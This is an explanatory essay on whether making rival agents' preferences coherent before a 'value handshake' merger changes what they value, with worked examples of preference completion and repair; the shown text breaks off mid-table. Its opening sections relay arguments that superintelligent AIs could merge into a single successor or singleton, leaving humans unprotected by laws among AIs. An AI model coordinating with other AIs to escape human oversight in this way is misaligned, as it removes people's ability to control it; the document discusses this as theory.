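# Does making rival agents' values coherent before a merger change what they value?

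## What would rival agents merge, and why would their values have to be coherent first?

A value handshake is an agreement between rival agents to replace themselves with one successor that pursues a compromise between their goals. The agents are usually superintelligent AI systems, which are far more capable than people at almost everything, and they make the agreement to avoid a war. Writers usually describe the compromise mathematically. Each agent has a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected number. The successor maximizes a weighted sum of the agents' functions.

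Some agents have no utility function. They may leave some pairs of options unranked, or their preferences may run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Before such an agent can join the usual kind of merger, someone has to turn its preferences into a single utility function. This step is called coherentizing, and there is generally more than one way to do it.

### From war to merger

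The usual illustration comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a half-serious essay for April Fools' Day. Humans build an AI that wants to convert the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet. If they fight, either could lose everything, and both would have to build weapons with resources they could have used for paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might end up too weak to resist a third party, or a losing superintelligence might find a way to ruin the universe for everyone. And since both AIs can predict who would win, and how, the war would be rather pointless.

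A paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI could sign a treaty that gives each half the universe. Alexander thinks they could do better by merging. If both agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a conflict, each can rewrite itself into an agreed successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. The successor can face any third party as a single power and put every resource to its best use without haggling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one galaxy can yield 10 units of paperclips or 4 of thumbtacks, and another can yield 4 of paperclips or 10 of thumbtacks. If the AIs split each galaxy in half, they get 7 units of each product. The successor would use all of the first galaxy for paperclips and all of the second for thumbtacks, and get 10 units of each.

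Alexander had used the phrase "values handshake" before, in *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), a short story that he reposted about five years after writing it. In the story, two superintelligences can perform a values handshake by adopting the vector average of their value systems. One character explains that both sides gain because most value systems are not diametrically opposed.

The computer engineer Wei Dai described the idea before it had its name, in *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list (Dai, 2008). He started with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of those costs but add agency costs, the losses that arise because the people who run a firm have interests of their own. Two AIs face the same choice,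 but the tradeoffs differ. They can build a third AI that optimizes a weighted average of their utility functions, check its design once during construction, and hand over all their information and physical assets. After that there is no manager to supervise. Dai thought this single check would be much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running, which a long-term trading partner would want to know.

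Dai reasoned that, if that is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily, step by step, into a singleton, which is one agent with no rivals. AIs that cannot physically merge could get the same result by each modifying itself to maximize a common function, provided that someone, such as a trusted third party, can verify and enforce the deal. That version may stall at the last step, because when only two blocs remain there is no third party.

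### The weighted sum

Call the parties A and B, and their utility functions U_A and U_B. The successor maximizes

W = w·U_A + (1−w)·U_B

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is A's merging weight and 1−w is B's. In Alexander's story w is 0.6. The parties have to bargain over it: *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) describes two players who jointly build a machine and must settle "how much" it will prioritize each of them.

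Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, take the recommendation to add the parties' utility functions from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better for one party without doing worse for another. When the parties agree about the probabilities, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights.

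We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. The successor can choose randomly between any two policies, with any odds, so every point on the straight line between two achievable points is also achievable. The achievable points therefore fill a shape with no dents. At any point on the outer edge, where neither party can gain except at the other's expense, some straight line touches the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights on the two utilities for which no other point has a higher weighted sum.

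A weight of 60% does not guarantee a 60% share, though. Suppose every tonne of matter makes one paperclip or one thumbtack, and each AI's utility is the number of its own product. A tonne is then worth 0.6 to the successor as a paperclip and 0.4 as a thumbtack, so the successor makes only paperclips. Diminishing returns can produce a 60-40 split. With logarithmic utilities, the successor maximizes 0.6·ln(x) + 0.4·ln(1−x), where x is the share of matter made into paperclips, and this peaks at x = 0.6.

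Dai (2008) noticed a problem of this kind within two months. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* supposes that a paperclip AI and a staple AI each get 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the universe becomes its own product, and 0 otherwise. A successor that maximizes the sum will pursue whichever goal is likelier to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the less likely goal can predict this, so it refuses to merge. It would accept something close to a coin toss between the two goals, but a maximizer of expected utility never values a coin toss more than the better of its two possible results.

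Disagreement about facts causes a separate problem. In an example from Critch and Russell, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets utility 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An even split is worth 20 to each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot cannot carry out this policy if it applies fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's expected utilities after seeing the cake. Critch and Russell show that a Pareto-optimal agent must shift weight over time toward whichever party's beliefs better predict its observations.

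So the weighted sum is less general than it first appears. It is still the natural starting point for parties who share the same beliefs, but incoherent values cause problems even for them.

### What a utility function requires

To choose between two futures X and Y, the successor has to work out

W(X) − W(Y) = w·[U_A(X) − U_A(Y)] + (1−w)·[U_B(X) − U_B(Y)]

If A favours X and B favours Y, the answer depends on the size of each bracket, so the successor needs to know how much B prefers Y, not only that it does. If B has no view about X and Y, the second bracket is undefined and the sum can't be calculated.

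John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 which agents can supply such numbers. They are the agents whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, it likes x at least as much as z.
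- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third prospect, at the same odds, does not change which of them the agent prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a 30% chance of tea, with water otherwise, to a 30% chance of coffee, with water otherwise.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers x to y and y to z, then at some odds a gamble between x and z is exactly as good to it as y for certain.

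The last axiom indicates how to find the numbers. We assign 1 to the agent's best outcome and 0 to its worst. To find the utility of an outcome y that falls between them, we offer the agent a choice between y and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. We raise p from zero until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.7, y has utility 0.7.

This procedure does not fix the function's zero or unit, since an agent with the function U behaves exactly like one with 10·U + 3. Two parties who want to add their functions therefore also need normalization, a rule that puts both functions on a common scale. But each party must already have a function before normalization can be applied.

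### Gaps, ties and contradictions

Suppose we run the same procedure on an agent with incomplete preferences. As p rises, the agent at first prefers y to the gamble. It might stop preferring y at p = 0.4 but not start preferring the gamble until p = 0.8. Between those values it prefers neither. The agent can't be indifferent over that whole range, because it would then rate gambles with p = 0.5 and p = 0.7 as exactly equal to y, and therefore equal to each other, when the gamble with p = 0.7 is plainly better.

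Philosophers use this observation in the small-improvement test. Suppose someone has two job offers, one in a mountain village and one in a capital city, and prefers neither. Now suppose the village salary rises by a hundred pounds a year. If the two jobs had been equally good for this person, the extra money would make them prefer the village. Very often they remain as torn as before. In that case the jobs were incomparable, which means that neither was better and they were not equally good. The test needs the improved offer because a person might just pick one of the original jobs in either case, so that choice cannot show whether the jobs were equally good or incomparable.

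A careless negotiator who recorded every gap as a tie would introduce a contradiction that the person's actual preferences didn't contain. The record would make the plain village job equal to the city job, and the city job equal to the improved village job, while still ranking the improved village job above the plain one. No set of numbers can represent all three comparisons.

Gaps and contradictions in an agent's preferences also need different treatment. Filling a gap, or completion, adds preferences and can leave all the existing ones in place. Removing a contradiction, or repair, requires weakening, deleting or reversing at least one existing preference. For example, if an agent prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, its utility function would need U(x) > U(y) > U(z) > U(x), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. Since only repair has to alter preferences the agent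 already had, a conclusion about one process does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Machines with no utility function to hand over

All this may seem irrelevant if AI systems do not contain utility functions. Readers raised this objection to Dai's later post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). Dai argued that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not count on the same laws to protect them. Dai also argued that an AI unable to merge would be at a competitive disadvantage. Readers replied that even an advanced AI that behaves like a utility maximizer may have its utility function somewhere inside a neural network, in a form that is hard to write down.

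Dai answered that nobody needs to write it down. The AIs would only have to isolate the parts of their networks that encode the functions, then optimize for a weighted average of the two outputs. Dai conceded that setting the weights would probably require a closer look inside the networks. If some AIs couldn't separate those parts from the rest, other AIs that were nearly as intelligent and had cleanly separable values would be able to merge and would outcompete them. Dai later added that AIs with simple values would have an advantage in this.

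That deals with the problem of notation, and perhaps location, but not coherence. A component that takes in an outcome and puts out a number already ranks all outcomes, without gaps or cycles, because numbers are ordered. This is why two such components are easy to average. A network might instead compare options two at a time and rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, or it might weigh several considerations differently in different contexts. It would then contain nothing to average, however skilfully anyone took it apart.

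One participant in *another argument against maximizer centric alignment*, a LessWrong discussion, distinguishes the claim that powerful agents are approximately well described as expected utility maximizers from the claim that an AI has an explicit utility function from the moment someone turns it on. If only the first claim is true of an agent, its partners might reconstruct a utility function from its choices. But when the description is only approximate, several functions may fit those choices about equally well, and someone still has to select one.

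There is also reason to expect that at least some parties will have incoherent values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes three assumptions that AI researchers often make about people: that they roughly maximize expected utility, that utility or reward functions can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately represent their values. If human values have gaps, an AI that represented them faithfully in a negotiation could well have the same gaps. The paper also disputes expected utility theory as a standard for advanced AI systems, so a party's designers might not be trying to give it a single utility function.

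### Alpha and Beta

In an invented example, Alpha has a utility function. Beta values forests and cities, and more of each is better, but it has no fixed exchange rate between them. The weight on forests, t, can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and the weight on cities is 1−t. Further research wouldn't narrow this range, because Beta's values don't specify the weight any more precisely. Beta prefers one future to another if the first scores higher at every t in the range. If neither does, Beta leaves them unranked, unless they score the same at every t.

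This means Beta will always give up a unit of forest for more than four units of city, and never for less than a quarter of a unit. Between those rates it has no preference.

Three futures are available:

| Future | Alpha's utility | Forests | Cities | Beta's score at weight t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 4 | 10 | 2 | 2 + 8t |
| R | 4 | 2 | 10 | 10 − 8t |

Alpha wants P and is indifferent between Q and R. Beta prefers both Q and R to P, whatever the value of t. It has no ranking between Q and R, because Q scores 3.6 and R scores 8.4 at t = 0.2, and the scores are reversed at t = 0.8.

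So neither party ranks Q above R or R above Q, but the small-improvement test shows that Alpha is indifferent between them, while Beta's preferences have a gap. If Alpha's utility from Q rises by any amount, Alpha will choose Q over R. Adding a whole unit of forest to Q raises Beta's score for it to 2 + 9t, so Beta prefers the improved Q to the old one. But Beta still can't rank the improved Q against R, which leads by 6.8 to 5.6 at t = 0.4 and trails by 5.2 to 7.4 at t = 0.6. Beta's preferences contain no cycle, so they need a completion, and each t in the range gives a different one.

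Before Alpha and Beta can merge by weighted sum, someone must choose a value of t. Does anything in Beta's values support one choice over the others? If not, and the successor always acts on the chosen t, has the merger erased something Beta valued, or has it only ended Beta's hesitation? Alpha's function is already complete, so Alpha has nothing to settle. Does the procedure favour Alpha for that reason?

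## How many utility functions fit the same incomplete values?

Each weight t on forests from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a different completion of Beta's preferences. Incomplete preferences normally have more than one completion, whether the agent ranks a plain list of options or a set of gambles over those options.

### Filling the gaps in a ranking

In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that any partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs of options unranked, can be extended to a total order, which ranks every pair. With finitely many options, we can pick an unranked pair, put either option above the other, add whatever follows by transitivity, and repeat until every pair is ranked. This never creates a cycle. If putting x above y created one, a chain of preferences would already lead from y down to x, so the pair would already have been ranked. For infinite sets the proof uses the axiom of choice,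 so it shows that a total order exists without giving a method for finding one.

At each step, either option could be ranked higher, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one over the other. An agent that starts with no ranking among ten options could end up with any of 3,628,800 strict orders. Beta's incomplete ranking of P, Q and R has only three completions. P comes last in all of them, and Q is above R, below it or level with it.

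### From rankings to gambles

The successor needs numbers as well as a ranking, so we have to consider gambles. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of utility theory's axioms and doubted that rationality requires it. He imagined someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the gamble if the chances are reversed. This person might be unwilling to name the exact odds at which the preference switches.

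Aumann showed that an agent like this can still have a utility function in a weaker sense. If the agent prefers x to y, the function gives x the higher number. Many different functions meet this condition, and x can have a higher number than y even if the agent doesn't prefer x. Aumann (1964) later corrected one of the paper's theorems, which holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences or if a stronger continuity assumption is met.

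A single function of this kind doesn't show which options an agent never ranked. Suppose a negotiator has only Beta's function at t = 0.5, which gives Q and R a score of 6 each. The negotiator can't tell whether Beta thought them equally good or never ranked them. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok keep this information by using a set of functions in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* (a working paper, published in a journal in 2004). The agent likes one gamble at least as much as another if and only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. (Beta's own rule differs only where two options tie at some values of t and not at others.) The functions are like members of a committee that acts only when they all agree, a comparison that *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) also uses.

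Dubra and his co-authors prove that such a set exists if the agent's preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness and the possible outcomes form a compact metric space, as any finite list of outcomes does.

We can see where the set comes from by drawing each possible change in the world as an arrow, with the change in forests on one axis and the change in cities on the other. By independence, whether Beta welcomes a change depends only on the arrow's direction, not on the starting point or the probability that the change will happen. By transitivity, if Beta welcomes two changes, it also welcomes their sum. The welcome arrows therefore fill a wedge. If Beta's preferences were complete, the wedge would be half the plane, and one utility function would describe them. Beta's wedge is narrower, so many lines through the origin have the whole wedge on one side. There is one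 such line for each t from 0.2 to 0.8, and completing Beta's preferences means choosing one of them.

The functions at t = 0.2 and t = 0.8 are enough to describe the wedge, because a change that raises the score at both ends of the range also raises it everywhere in between. So we could leave out the functions in the middle without altering any of Beta's preferences. Dubra and his co-authors show that the set is unique in a well-defined sense that allows for harmless differences like this, but their theorem doesn't single out any function in the set.

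The axioms also exclude agents with cyclic preferences, which violate transitivity, and some agents whose preferences contain no contradiction but violate continuity. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, describe a person who values fame, love and money. She can't rank one unit of fame against one unit of love, though she prefers two units of either to one of the other. She finds both infinitely more valuable than money, so she would take any chance of fame, however small, over a sum of money for certain. No ordinary utility function can represent this, because the utility of the money would have to be below that of every such gamble, and so no higher than the utility of getting nothing. Yet she prefers the money to nothing. McCarthy and his co-authors represent her preferences with lists of numbers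 instead. Giving her a single utility function would require changing a preference she already has (repair), not just adding missing ones (completion).

### What the successor does at each weight

Beta's preferences do satisfy the conditions, so we can work out what Alpha and Beta's successor would do for each t. At equal merging weights, the three futures score

W(P) = 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.5

W(Q) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (2 + 8t) = 3 + 4t

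W(R) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 8t) = 7 − 4t

| t | W(P) | W(Q) | W(R) | Successor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 6.2 | R |
| 0.375 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | P or R |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | P |
| 0.625 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | P or Q |
| 0.8 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 3.8 | Q |

For t between 0.375 and 0.625, the successor chooses P, which is Beta's worst future at every t. Alpha loses 7 units of utility if the successor chooses Q or R instead of P, so at equal weights Beta has to gain more than 7 to make up for it. The better of Q and R gives Beta 8.4 at either end of the range, but only 6 in the middle. (These thresholds would move if someone rescaled either party's function.)

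The value of t affects both the choice between Q and R, which Beta had not ranked, and whether Beta gets either of them. Beta's completed ranking is Q, then R, then P at both t = 0.55 and t = 0.8. But the successor chooses P at t = 0.55 and Q at t = 0.8, because the gap between Q and P rises from 6.4 to 8.4. So we can't predict the merger's outcome from a completed ranking alone.

### The midpoint and the simplest function

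A negotiator who doesn't want to pick t by hand could follow a rule. The obvious one is to take the middle of the range, t = 0.5, which leads to P.

The middle depends on how we describe the range. We could also describe Beta's values by the number of cities that one forest is worth, t/(1−t). This runs from 0.25 to 4, and its midpoint, 2.125, corresponds to t = 0.68, so the successor chooses Q. If we instead use the number of forests that one city is worth, the range and midpoint are the same, but the midpoint corresponds to t = 0.32, so the successor chooses R. All three descriptions contain the same information about Beta.

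We could also choose the function with the shortest description among those that fit Beta's preferences. This excludes simply ignoring cities, because Beta prefers more of them. "Add the forests to the cities" fits, and it is hard to find a shorter function that does. It again gives t = 0.5, but this result depends on the units. If someone recorded the same forests in units half the size, the same formula would make each old unit of forest worth two cities. Then t = 2/3, which is still within Beta's range, and the successor chooses Q. In both cases Beta gets an exchange rate from how someone wrote its values down.

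### The nearest complete ranking

Perhaps we should change Beta as little as possible. In *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, Nishimura and Ok (2023) look for the complete ranking of a finite list of options that is nearest to an incomplete one. Which ranking is nearest depends on how we measure distance.

The standard measure of distance between preferences, which John Kemeny and Laurie Snell introduced and Kenneth Bogart extended, counts pairwise disagreements. Nishimura and Ok think it overlooks the purpose of preferences, which is to make choices. Suppose an agent ranks five options from x₁, the best, to x₅, the worst. Swapping x₁ and x₂ produces a pairwise distance of 2, and so does swapping x₄ and x₅. But swapping the bottom two changes the agent's choice only when the menu contains just those two options, while swapping the top two changes it for all eight menus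 that contain both.

Their own measure, the top-difference metric, compares the choices directly. A menu is any non-empty selection from the list. An option is choosable from a menu if the agent ranks nothing else on the menu above it. For each menu, we count the options that are choosable under one ranking but not under the other, and we add up the counts:

D(≽, ⊵) = Σ |M(S, ≽) △ M(S, ⊵)|

The sum is over every menu S. M(S, ≽) is the set of options that can be chosen from S under the ranking ≽, and △ gives the options in exactly one of the two sets. Swapping the bottom two of the five options now gives a distance of 2, while swapping the top two gives 16.

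The two measures give different closest rankings for Beta. If Beta's completed ranking ties Q and R, it can still choose either from any menu where it could before, so the top-difference distance is 0. If the ranking puts Q above R, Beta can no longer choose R from {Q, R} or {P, Q, R}, so the distance is 2. By pairwise counting, the strict ranking is closer because it adds only one statement to Beta's preferences, that Q is at least as good as R, while a tie also adds that R is at least as good as Q.

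In general, pairwise counting puts every completion without new ties at the same distance from the original, so it can't help us choose between ranking Q above R and ranking R above Q, or among the millions of strict orders of ten unranked options.

Nishimura and Ok's main theorem is that every nearest complete ranking under the top-difference metric is a maximal completion: it keeps all the agent's strict preferences and ties, and we can't add any more ties without contradicting one of those strict preferences. The metric's definition doesn't itself require the nearest ranking to respect the agent's preferences. The proof is long because a ranking that violates them can match the agent's choices better on many individual menus, so Nishimura and Ok have to show that it always does worse over all the menus together.

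This result is reassuring for someone who wants to preserve an agent's values, but the method also gives the agent attitudes towards options it has no view about. Suppose an agent ranks a above b and b above c, and can't compare x with any of them. This ranking has seven completions. The nearest makes x level with a, the agent's favourite, at a distance of 3. Making x level with b gives 5, making it level with c gives 6, and any strict placement gives 7. The tie with a is nearest because the agent ranks nothing above x, so x is choosable from every menu that includes it, and a tie at the top preserves this.

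Adding inferior options can move an option x from the top of the nearest ranking to the bottom, even though nobody has learned anything new about x. Suppose an agent prefers a to one or more inferior options, doesn't rank those against one another, and can't compare x with anything. If there is one inferior option, the nearest complete ranking puts x level with a. If there are two, x can go level with a or with the inferior options, and both rankings are equally near. If there are three or more, x goes to the bottom with the inferior options.

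Nishimura and Ok also solve a case that resembles Beta's. The options lie on a square grid, and the agent judges only that more of either good is better. The only nearest complete ranking adds the two coordinates, which means t = 0.5 for forests and cities. They get a similar result for an agent that ranks sets of goods and judges only that a set is at least as good as any of its subsets. The nearest complete ranking then orders sets by how many goods they contain. They add that this doesn't justify counting in practice if there is reason to think some goods matter more than others.

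The most extreme case is an agent that can't compare any two options. Every complete ranking is then a completion. The nearest is total indifference, at distance zero from the original, because both kinds of agent may choose anything from any menu. That may be acceptable if we only want to predict choices, but in a merger it would leave the agent with no influence. An indifferent party has the same utility for every outcome, so it adds a constant to the weighted sum, which never changes which option ranks highest. The successor would do what the other party wanted, even if the agent had cared a great deal about the options and been torn between them.

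### The most cautious completion

Another rule is to judge each option by its worst case. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) gives a foundation for this rule. The agent in that paper knows what it wants but is unsure of the probabilities, so it considers a set of probability estimates.

In this model, the agent has two preference relations. A preference is objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, which here means that one option has at least as high an expected utility as the other under every estimate. This relation leaves some pairs of options unranked. The agent still has to make decisions, so it also has a complete relation made up of subjectively rational preferences, which are those that nobody can convince the agent are wrong.

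Two axioms connect the relations. Consistency requires the agent to keep every objectively rational preference in the complete relation. Caution applies when the agent compares an uncertain option with a safe one, whose value doesn't depend on the unknown probabilities. The agent must like the safe option at least as much unless the uncertain one is objectively at least as good. Together with other standard conditions, these axioms imply the maxmin rule, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the set of estimates.

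Gilboa and his co-authors call Caution a "much more demanding assumption" than Consistency, and acknowledge the common complaint that judging an option by its worst case is unreasonable. Worst-case evaluation is one end of a range. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) studies completions of another incomplete relation. The simplest version gives weight α to the best case and 1−α to the worst, so α = 0 is the maxmin rule and α = 1 counts only the best case. In a related model, *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) finds that the cautious completion is the most ambiguity-averse.

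We can apply the same approach to Beta, using the weights on forests in place of the probabilities. Q and R both have a worst case of 3.6, Q at t = 0.2 and R at t = 0.8. At equal merging weights, each scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3.6 = 3.8, so the successor chooses P. In the best case, Q and R are each worth 8.4 to Beta and score 6.2, so the successor chooses one of them. Between these extremes, they beat P if α is above about 0.71. Beta's values don't determine how optimistic to be about its own exchange rate.

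Uncertainty about values raises a further problem. Gilboa's agent has one utility function, so it can compare worst cases under different probabilities on a single scale. Beta has a different utility function for each t, so it has no such common scale. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) describes a model called *cautious expected utility*, which avoids this problem by finding the amount of money that is as good as a given gamble under each function, then taking the lowest amount.

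Beta has no money, but we can measure value in forests. Q is as good as 18 forests with no cities at t = 0.2, and 10.5 at t = 0.8. For R, the number falls from 42 to 4.5. The cautious choice is now Q, because its lowest value is higher. If we measure in cities instead, the same calculation favours R. The cautious choice is therefore the future with more of whichever good we use as the measure. Q and R tied earlier because I measured futures in equal bundles of forests and cities.

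Even if we settle on a measure, the result isn't the kind of utility function the merger needs. If we use equal bundles as the measure again, a fair coin toss between Q and R has an expected score of 0.5 × (2 + 8t) + 0.5 × (10 − 8t) = 6, whatever the value of t. Its worst case is therefore 6, while Q and R each have a worst case of 3.6. A cautious Beta would rate Q and R as equally good but strictly prefer a coin toss between them, which violates independence.

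Gilboa and his co-authors accept this. They argue that an agent needn't be embarrassed by such a preference, because mixing two uncertain options can cancel out the uncertainty. But they also point out that if we insist on independence, the set of estimates in the complete relation shrinks to just one from the original set, and that some people will find the choice of estimate too arbitrary. For Beta, that means choosing a single t again.

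### Does a completion contradict anything Beta held?

A negotiator could still defend the procedure by telling Beta that it has lost nothing, since every t in the range preserves all its rankings.

This is correct as a claim about rankings, but a completion does more than turn gaps into ties. Beta can't rank R against either Q or the improved Q, which has one more unit of forest. As with the village and city jobs, R can't be level with both, so every completion must add at least one strict preference that Beta didn't have. At t = 0.5, for example, R is level with the original Q, but the improved Q scores 6.5 to R's 6. The completed Beta would therefore never choose R over the improved Q, which Beta was free to do before.

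Beta would have had to choose eventually, as defenders can point out, but an agent can choose R today without adopting a general policy on forests and cities. A utility function applies the same exchange rate to every later decision. At t = 0.2, the successor treats losing three forests for one more city as a gain for Beta, although Beta never preferred that trade. Aumann asked whether it is rational to force decisions in cases like these.

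The defence also applies equally to t = 0.2, t = 0.5 and t = 0.8, which lead the successor to R, P and Q respectively. It can show that a completion is permissible, but it can't give Beta a reason to accept that completion over another that would have led to a different future.

Whether Beta has lost something it valued depends on why the gap was there. If Beta had never considered how to trade forests against cities, choosing a t answers an open question. But if Beta had considered it and concluded that no exact exchange rate exists, every t contradicts that conclusion, even though it preserves all of Beta's rankings.

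## What is lost when contradictory preferences are repaired?

Completing Beta's preferences left all its rankings in place. We can't do the same for another agent, Gamma, that prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Suzumura (2002) restates his 1976 result that a set of preferences extends to a full ranking if and only if every cycle in it consists entirely of ties. We can rank all the options in a cycle of ties at the same level, but a single strict preference in the cycle makes completion impossible.

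In *Theory Szpilrajn*, a computer-checked treatment of these theorems, an extension must keep every strict preference as well as every judgement that one option is at least as good as another. If it only had to keep the "at least as good" judgements, we could extend any preferences by declaring all options equally good.

No utility function can keep all three of Gamma's preferences, so a repair must either reverse at least one of them or turn all three into ties. A negotiator can't delete "z over x" and leave that pair open. If Gamma still prefers x to y and y to z, transitivity puts x above z, which reverses the deleted preference.

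### Reversing as little as possible

The obvious repair is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the agent's preferences. Sports leagues face the same problem. *On the Minimum Violations Ranking of a Tournament* looks for the ranking that least often places a player above someone who beat them. This uses Kemeny's distance, the count of pairwise disagreements we discussed when filling gaps.

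Three different rankings each contradict one of Gamma's preferences, so counting contradictions leaves them tied. The strengths of the preferences can break the tie. In an invented example, Gamma would give up 3 units of forest to get x instead of y, 3 to get y instead of z, and only 1 to get z instead of x.

| Ranking, best first | Preferences reversed | Total strength reversed |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | z over x | 1 |
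| y, z, x | x over y | 3 |
| z, x, y | y over z | 3 |
| x, z, y | z over x, y over z | 4 |
| y, x, z | x over y, z over x | 4 |
| z, y, x | x over y, y over z | 6 |

Minimal reversal gives the ranking x, y, z. If all the strengths were equal, the rankings in the top three rows would tie. Each option comes first in one of those rankings and last in another, and Gamma's preferences then wouldn't favour any option over the others.

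Near-ties are almost as awkward. If Gamma preferred z to x by 2.9, the ranking x, y, z would override a preference of strength 2.9 and y, z, x would override one of strength 3, so a tiny error in measuring the strengths could move x from first place to last. This matters more when there are many options, because it is then very hard to find the ranking that overrides the least total strength. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2006) describe the task as NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that works in every large case. They found a reasonably fast way to get as close to the minimum as we like, but a ranking that overrides only slightly more than the best one may still look quite different.

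Minimal reversal also gives only a ranking, but the successor needs numerical utilities. Suppose the negotiator keeps the strengths of the two surviving preferences and sets U(x) = 6, U(y) = 3 and U(z) = 0. Gamma used to prefer z to x by 1, and now it prefers x to z by 6. The table lists this repair as a change of 1, but Gamma's preference between them has shifted by 7.

### Treating the nearest ranking as what is good for the agent

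Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, use a similar method to work out what is good for a person whose choices are inconsistent. They start with a record of which option the person chose from each menu, and how often. If a ranking puts three of the available options above the chosen one, that choice is three swaps away from the ranking. The swaps index is the smallest average number of swaps that any ranking can achieve:

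I = min over P of Σ f(A, a) · (number of options in A that P ranks above a)

Here P is a ranking, A is a menu, a is the option the person chose from it, and f(A, a) is the share of all observations in which the person chose a from A. Apesteguia and Ballester take the ranking with the lowest total as the best estimate of the person's welfare. Counting swaps gives some lapses more weight than others. Choosing the worst of ten options counts as nine swaps, while choosing the second best counts as one.

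There is a good argument for using the ranking that minimizes swaps when the inconsistencies are mistakes. Suppose a person has a true ranking but sometimes chooses badly, through inattention or a slip of the hand. Suppose also that for any two options, across all the menus that contain both, the person chooses the better one at least as often as the worse one, and strictly more often when the record includes the menu of just those two. Then the true ranking minimizes the number of swaps, and if the record includes every menu, it is the only ranking that does.

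Any ranking other than the true one has two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Exchanging them affects only the observations in which both were available and the person chose one of them. The exchange removes a swap each time the person chose the better option and adds one each time they chose the worse, so the total can't go up. Repeating this eventually produces the true ranking.

Apesteguia and Ballester show that several standard models of error meet the condition. The condition can fail if people overlook some options, because they may then rarely choose a very good option that they seldom notice. Lu and Netzer extend the result to consumers choosing among infinitely many bundles of goods, and again find that some models meet the condition and others violate it.

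In one of Apesteguia and Ballester's own examples, the method ranks x above z, although the person never chooses x when z is available. A rule that Bernheim and Rangel proposed in 2009 ranks z above x for exactly that reason. With illustrative numbers, the person chooses x from {x, y} in 45% of observations, y from {y, z} in another 45%, z from {x, z} in 5%, and y from all three in the last 5%. The ranking x, y, z needs one swap in each of the two rare cases, for an index of 0.10. Every other ranking has an index of at least 0.45, so the method selects x, y, z.

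The argument about mistakes doesn't cover this case. If we add up the choices over all menus, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, and no ranking meets the condition when the totals form a cycle. We can use the theorem to recover a ranking from errors that are small enough to leave no cycle in the totals, but not to determine whether a persistent cycle is an error.

Apesteguia and Ballester recommend more caution when the index is high. But the index can be low only because a conflicting choice seldom came up. Suppose we observe Gamma seven times, choosing x over y three times, y over z three times and z over x once. The index is 1/7, or about 14%, even though Gamma chose z over x the only time it had to choose between them.

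Nishimura's *transitive core*, which Apesteguia and Ballester discuss as an alternative, is more cautious. It ranks x above y only if x does at least as well as y against every other option. Gamma's x fails this test because y beats z but x loses to z. The other two pairs fail in the same way, so all three options become unranked. A negotiator who still needs a utility function must then choose a complete ranking, and the transitive core allows any of the 13 possible ones, including those with ties. The ranking z, y, x, for example, would reverse two of Gamma's three original preferences.

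### Splitting the strengths into two parts

Another approach is to change every preference a little. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, use least squares to find scores whose differences match the strengths of the preferences with the smallest total squared error. If we have compared every pair and give all pairs equal weight, each option's score is the sum of its margins over the others, counting defeats as negative, divided by the number of options.

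For Gamma, the scores are

x: (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3

y: (3 − 3)/3 = 0

z: (1 − 3)/3 = −2/3

The repaired Gamma ranks x, y, z, with steps of 2/3. To see what the repair removed, we subtract these differences from the original strengths:

| Preference | Original strength | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| y over z | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
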